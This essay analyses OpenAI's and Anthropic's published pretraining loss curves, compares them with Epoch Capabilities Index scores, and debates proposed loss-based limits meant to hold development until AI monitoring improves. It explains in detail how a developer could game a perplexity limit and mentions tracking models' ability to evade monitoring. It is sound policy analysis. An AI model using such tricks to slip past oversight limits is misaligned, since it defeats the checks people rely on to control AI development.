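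The tokenizer change of 2024 came too early to explain this break, but a second change could in principle have caused it. If OpenAI had switched to tokens that covered 13 percent less text on average, that alone would have lowered the loss from 0.871 to 0.761 nats per token, which is the entire drop between February and November. Comparing the losses in bits per byte would show whether a tokenizer change caused the break.

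Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact is harder to rule out. The small test text is probably not the cause, because every model was tested on the same text, and an unusually easy set of files would lower the whole curve without bending it much. But the growing share of code in training, which Ord mentions, could bend it.

Finally, AI may have begun to speed up the research, though it is a more plausible cause of the later falls than of the break itself. Pachocki's chart labels the base model of February 2026 a useful programmer, so the break came just as OpenAI's models became good at the work. But GPT-5.5 was released in April, and if a large run takes three to four months, OpenAI began training its base model by about the turn of the year and did the research behind it even earlier. Staff can use a model before its release, so AI may still have helped somewhat.

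Delayed gains should run out, whereas gains from AI-aided research should continue or grow. The fall in loss had not slowed by November, when the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was already 0.029 nats below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But gw's account would also lead us to expect this if OpenAI was still scaling up, so another year of data would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart.

### Equal loss and different scores

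The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly measures how capability changed over the same period. The next table combines the losses in Pachocki's chart with ECI scores from Epoch AI.

| Step | Months | Fall in loss (nats per token) | Rise in ECI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 | 0.009 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 0 | 13.9 |
| o1 to o3 | 4 | 0.002 | 4.4 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0.014 | 6.3 |
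| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 0.060 | 7.8 |

Loss fell by 0.025 nats over the first four steps, while the score rose by 27 points. In the last step, loss fell by more than twice as much, but the score rose by 8 points. The score rose most from GPT-4o to o1, although loss did not fall.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the index. Epoch AI's figures are 128.8 and 147.1, a gap of 18 points instead of 22. A model with lower loss can also have a lower score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Jared Kaplan's article on Anthropic's losses, gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137, 12 points below o3, although GPT-4.5's loss was 0.026 nats lower.

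OpenAI changed more than the amount of reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 make a tighter comparison, because they share a base model, and therefore a pretraining loss, and came out less than a month apart. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7, and their 90 percent intervals don't overlap.

Some of the gain at equal loss came from something other than training models to reason at length. GPT-4.1, which answers without a long chain of thought, scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was only 0.002 nats lower. Better fine-tuning or a better mixture of training data could explain that gap.

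Loss is still relevant. Among OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, all trained to reason, every fall in loss came with a higher ECI. This fits the idea that loss predicts how capable a base model could become, and later training determines how much of that potential the finished model can use. But the evidence is weak, because OpenAI was improving pretraining and later training at the same time.

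### Two breaks at different times

Epoch AI finds that the best available ECI score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. The faster trend starts with o1-mini in September 2024, and a single straight line fits it until June 2026. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the change in April 2024, so the exact date is uncertain. OpenAI's loss was almost flat throughout 2024, so no change in loss matched the faster gains in capability. Loss began to fall faster about a year and a half later, but capability gains did not speed up to match.

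The second half of that statement needs checking, because Epoch AI's trend covers the best model from any company. For OpenAI alone, ECI rose at 9.5 points a year from o3 to GPT-5.2 and at 13.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 1.4 times as fast, while the loss fell about five times as fast. The scores are uncertain enough that even the 1.4 may be noise. Epoch AI took its data on September 1, too early to include GPT-6 Astra, but according to Techkoll, METR's researchers still saw no break in the trend in December. They also saw none in the METR Capability Index (MCI), which is part of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

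The lack of a break in the capability trend helps distinguish between the explanations for the falling loss. If AI had sped up OpenAI's research in general, it should have sped up reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and capability should have risen faster. A backlog in pretraining would have affected the loss first.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each trend was close to a straight line before and after the change. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents helping its researchers, but no one explained OpenAI's that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause, the start of large-scale reasoning training, which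 came later at Anthropic. This explanation is simpler, though the data on individual companies are sparse and noisy.

It is less clear how general the acceleration of 2024 was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of trend to past results on four measures of capability, then tested how well each predicted later results. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, an index made from the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration.

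### Better use of long answers

On December 5, 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch between loss and capability. According to Techkoll, they think models differ in how efficiently they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a task. A model that uses long outputs better can score higher with little change in its base model's loss. Models can write as much as they find useful on ECI and MCI, so this skill raises their scores on both indexes. In OpenAI's models, the balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of output tokens has shifted over time.

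A made-up example shows how this could produce the observed pattern. Suppose a model's score depends on its starting score at 100 output tokens, which rises as loss falls, and on how many points it gains each time its output becomes ten times as long.

| Model | Loss | Score with 100 tokens | Gain per tenfold increase in output | Score with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 110 | 2 | 114 |
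| Second | 0.90 | 110 | 7 | 124 |
| Third | 0.80 | 120 | 7 | 134 |

The score with long answers (last column) rises by 10 points each time. The first rise comes entirely from better use of tokens and the second entirely from lower loss. Plotted against time, the score would form a straight line, while the loss would stay flat and then drop.

The hypothesis also predicts that if evaluators had held every model to the same short output, scores would have risen slowly in 2024 and faster in 2026. Results from WeirdML V2 offer some support for the predicted slow rise in 2024. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and scores did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived. But limiting attempts does not limit the number of tokens a model can use, and Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. OpenAI's finding that models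 with lower loss can solve more problems without written reasoning is consistent with the predicted faster rise in 2026.

The hypothesis doesn't explain why the total stays so close to a straight line. The gains from longer answers would have had to slow down just as the gains from lower loss sped up. This could be chance, or it could happen because a company has a limited number of researchers and computers and moves them to whichever kind of training is producing gains. METR published the hypothesis as a research note, a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and the note does not necessarily represent the organisation's view.

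### Anthropic's losses

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic and other companies to follow OpenAI's example. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. METR added an assessment to its earlier analysis, which Techkoll summarises. Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat.

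The fall in Anthropic's loss also speeds up somewhat, even though Anthropic used different test files and a different tokenizer, so a fault in OpenAI's test is unlikely to be the whole explanation for OpenAI's break. A growing share of code in the training data could still be a cause, since it could affect both companies. The steadier fall at Anthropic also suggests that OpenAI's long flat stretch was specific to OpenAI, as gw argues, rather than part of a slowdown in all pretraining.

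Kaplan's main point is that neither curve shows the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which brought large gains in capability, measured by ECI among other things, with almost no change in loss. His examples include Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of ECI. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

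Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, whether or not they resemble what a person would have written, so a model can become more capable without predicting ordinary text any better. Even the finished model's loss is therefore an unreliable measure of its capability.

### What is one ECI point?

To say that equal falls in loss bring unequal gains in capability, one needs a scale on which to compare the gains. ECI looks like such a scale. The method behind it comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combine results from many benchmarks so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Epoch AI gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

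chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the known results. The units are then arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

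Equal steps on this scale multiply the odds of success on a question by the same factor. Suppose 10 points multiply the odds by e, about 2.7. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. Three successive gains of 10 points raise its success rate to 73, 88 and then 95 percent, so each gain adds fewer right answers than the one before.

Nothing in the data requires odds to be the right measure. If x stands for e^θ and y for e^b, the same formula becomes

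chance of a right answer = x^a / (x^a + y^a)

This version predicts the same benchmark results. But adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies x by a fixed factor, so a steady gain of 14 points a year becomes exponential growth in x. Ho and colleagues find that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, although their method uses no information about dates or compute. That regularity is real and makes the scale convenient for extrapolation, but it does not show that each point represents the same amount of capability.

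A forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares ECI to IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, because the intervals depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. The post likewise compares log loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it. It adds that the choice of benchmarks depends on what current models can do, so the acceleration that both ECI and METR's time horizons showed in 2024 might come from a shared measurement fault.

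Some of the findings survive these objections. The finding that o3 is more capable than GPT-4o at nearly equal loss depends only on the order of their scores, so it holds on any scale that keeps that order. The absence of a break in the pace of progress in early 2026 is not an effect of the units either. A smooth change of scale stretches progress just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so it can neither create nor remove a break on that date. But uncertainty could hide a small break, since the 90 percent interval widens from 3.2 points for o3 to 5.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

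Comparing the sizes of gains is riskier. The index rose by 14 points from GPT-4o to o1 and by 8 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the second gain could be the larger one on a scale that gave more weight to the hardest problems. Anyone who claims that a fall in loss brought more capability at one time than at another therefore has to specify how they measure capability.

A further difficulty is that scores from Anthropic's version of the index can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's. According to *Epoch AI*, an online page of reference notes, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link these internal benchmarks with the public ones.

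### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a policy. He proposes that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. In the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki justifies using loss by saying that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through better compression. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many such schemes.

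Kaplan shares the aim of preventing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which oaoage summarises. The most basic is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below 0.88 nats on OpenAI's test. The rule would have blocked GPT-4.5, at 0.876, and allowed GPT-5.2, at 0.888, which scored 16 points higher on ECI. Pachocki could reply that he would combine loss with other measurements, but the example suggests that the limit would then depend heavily on those measurements.

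Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change a model's loss by changing how they train it or format the test. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, where he suspects it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming useful capabilities. For example, suppose a developer mixes a model's predictions with random guesses spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, giving the guesses 5 percent of the weight. The probability of nearly every right token falls by about 5 percent, which adds 0.051 nats to the loss. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, yet the model still ranks tokens in the same order, so a user who always takes the most probable token sees identical answers.

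Davidmanheim replies that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other measures, but agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple. An outside auditor with access to the model could detect and undo this sabotage. Subtler methods, such as excluding text similar to the test text from the training data, would be harder to catch.

The third drawback concerns incentives. A limit on pretraining would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman likewise warns that algorithmic progress would accumulate during the pause, which could end abruptly if someone stole the methods. He prefers caps on compute, but better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. For that reason,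 a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone. A loss limit does catch more efficient pretraining, as long as the developer actually trains the model.

A single limit on loss per token would be unfair because companies use different tokenizers. Suppose two companies' models predict a shared text equally well, but the second company's tokenizer splits it into 1.3 times as many tokens. If the first model has a loss of 0.75 nats per token, the second has 0.58. Under a limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. Anthropic, with its finer tokenizer, would be in the second company's position. The OpenAI employees who called the adjustment easy also stressed that nobody had proposed a specific formula. They are right that the conversion is easy, since measuring loss in bits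 per byte would handle it. It is harder to find a text that every company can be tested on and none has trained on, and neither company's private code would meet that requirement.

Stein-Perlman's last objection, which applies to any limit of this kind, is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to resume, so a milestone might be impossible to define or reach. Kaplan concedes much of this. According to oaoage, he writes that the available evidence is preliminary and circumstantial and that no solid science of alignment exists yet.

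Kaplan's alternative is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. Tracking capability would cover reinforcement learning, but a capability index needs tests that the best models have not mastered, and Lorica notes that loss has held up while many benchmarks became obsolete. A loss limit of 0.88 nats and an ECI limit of 145 would together have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3, but either limit alone would have allowed one of them.
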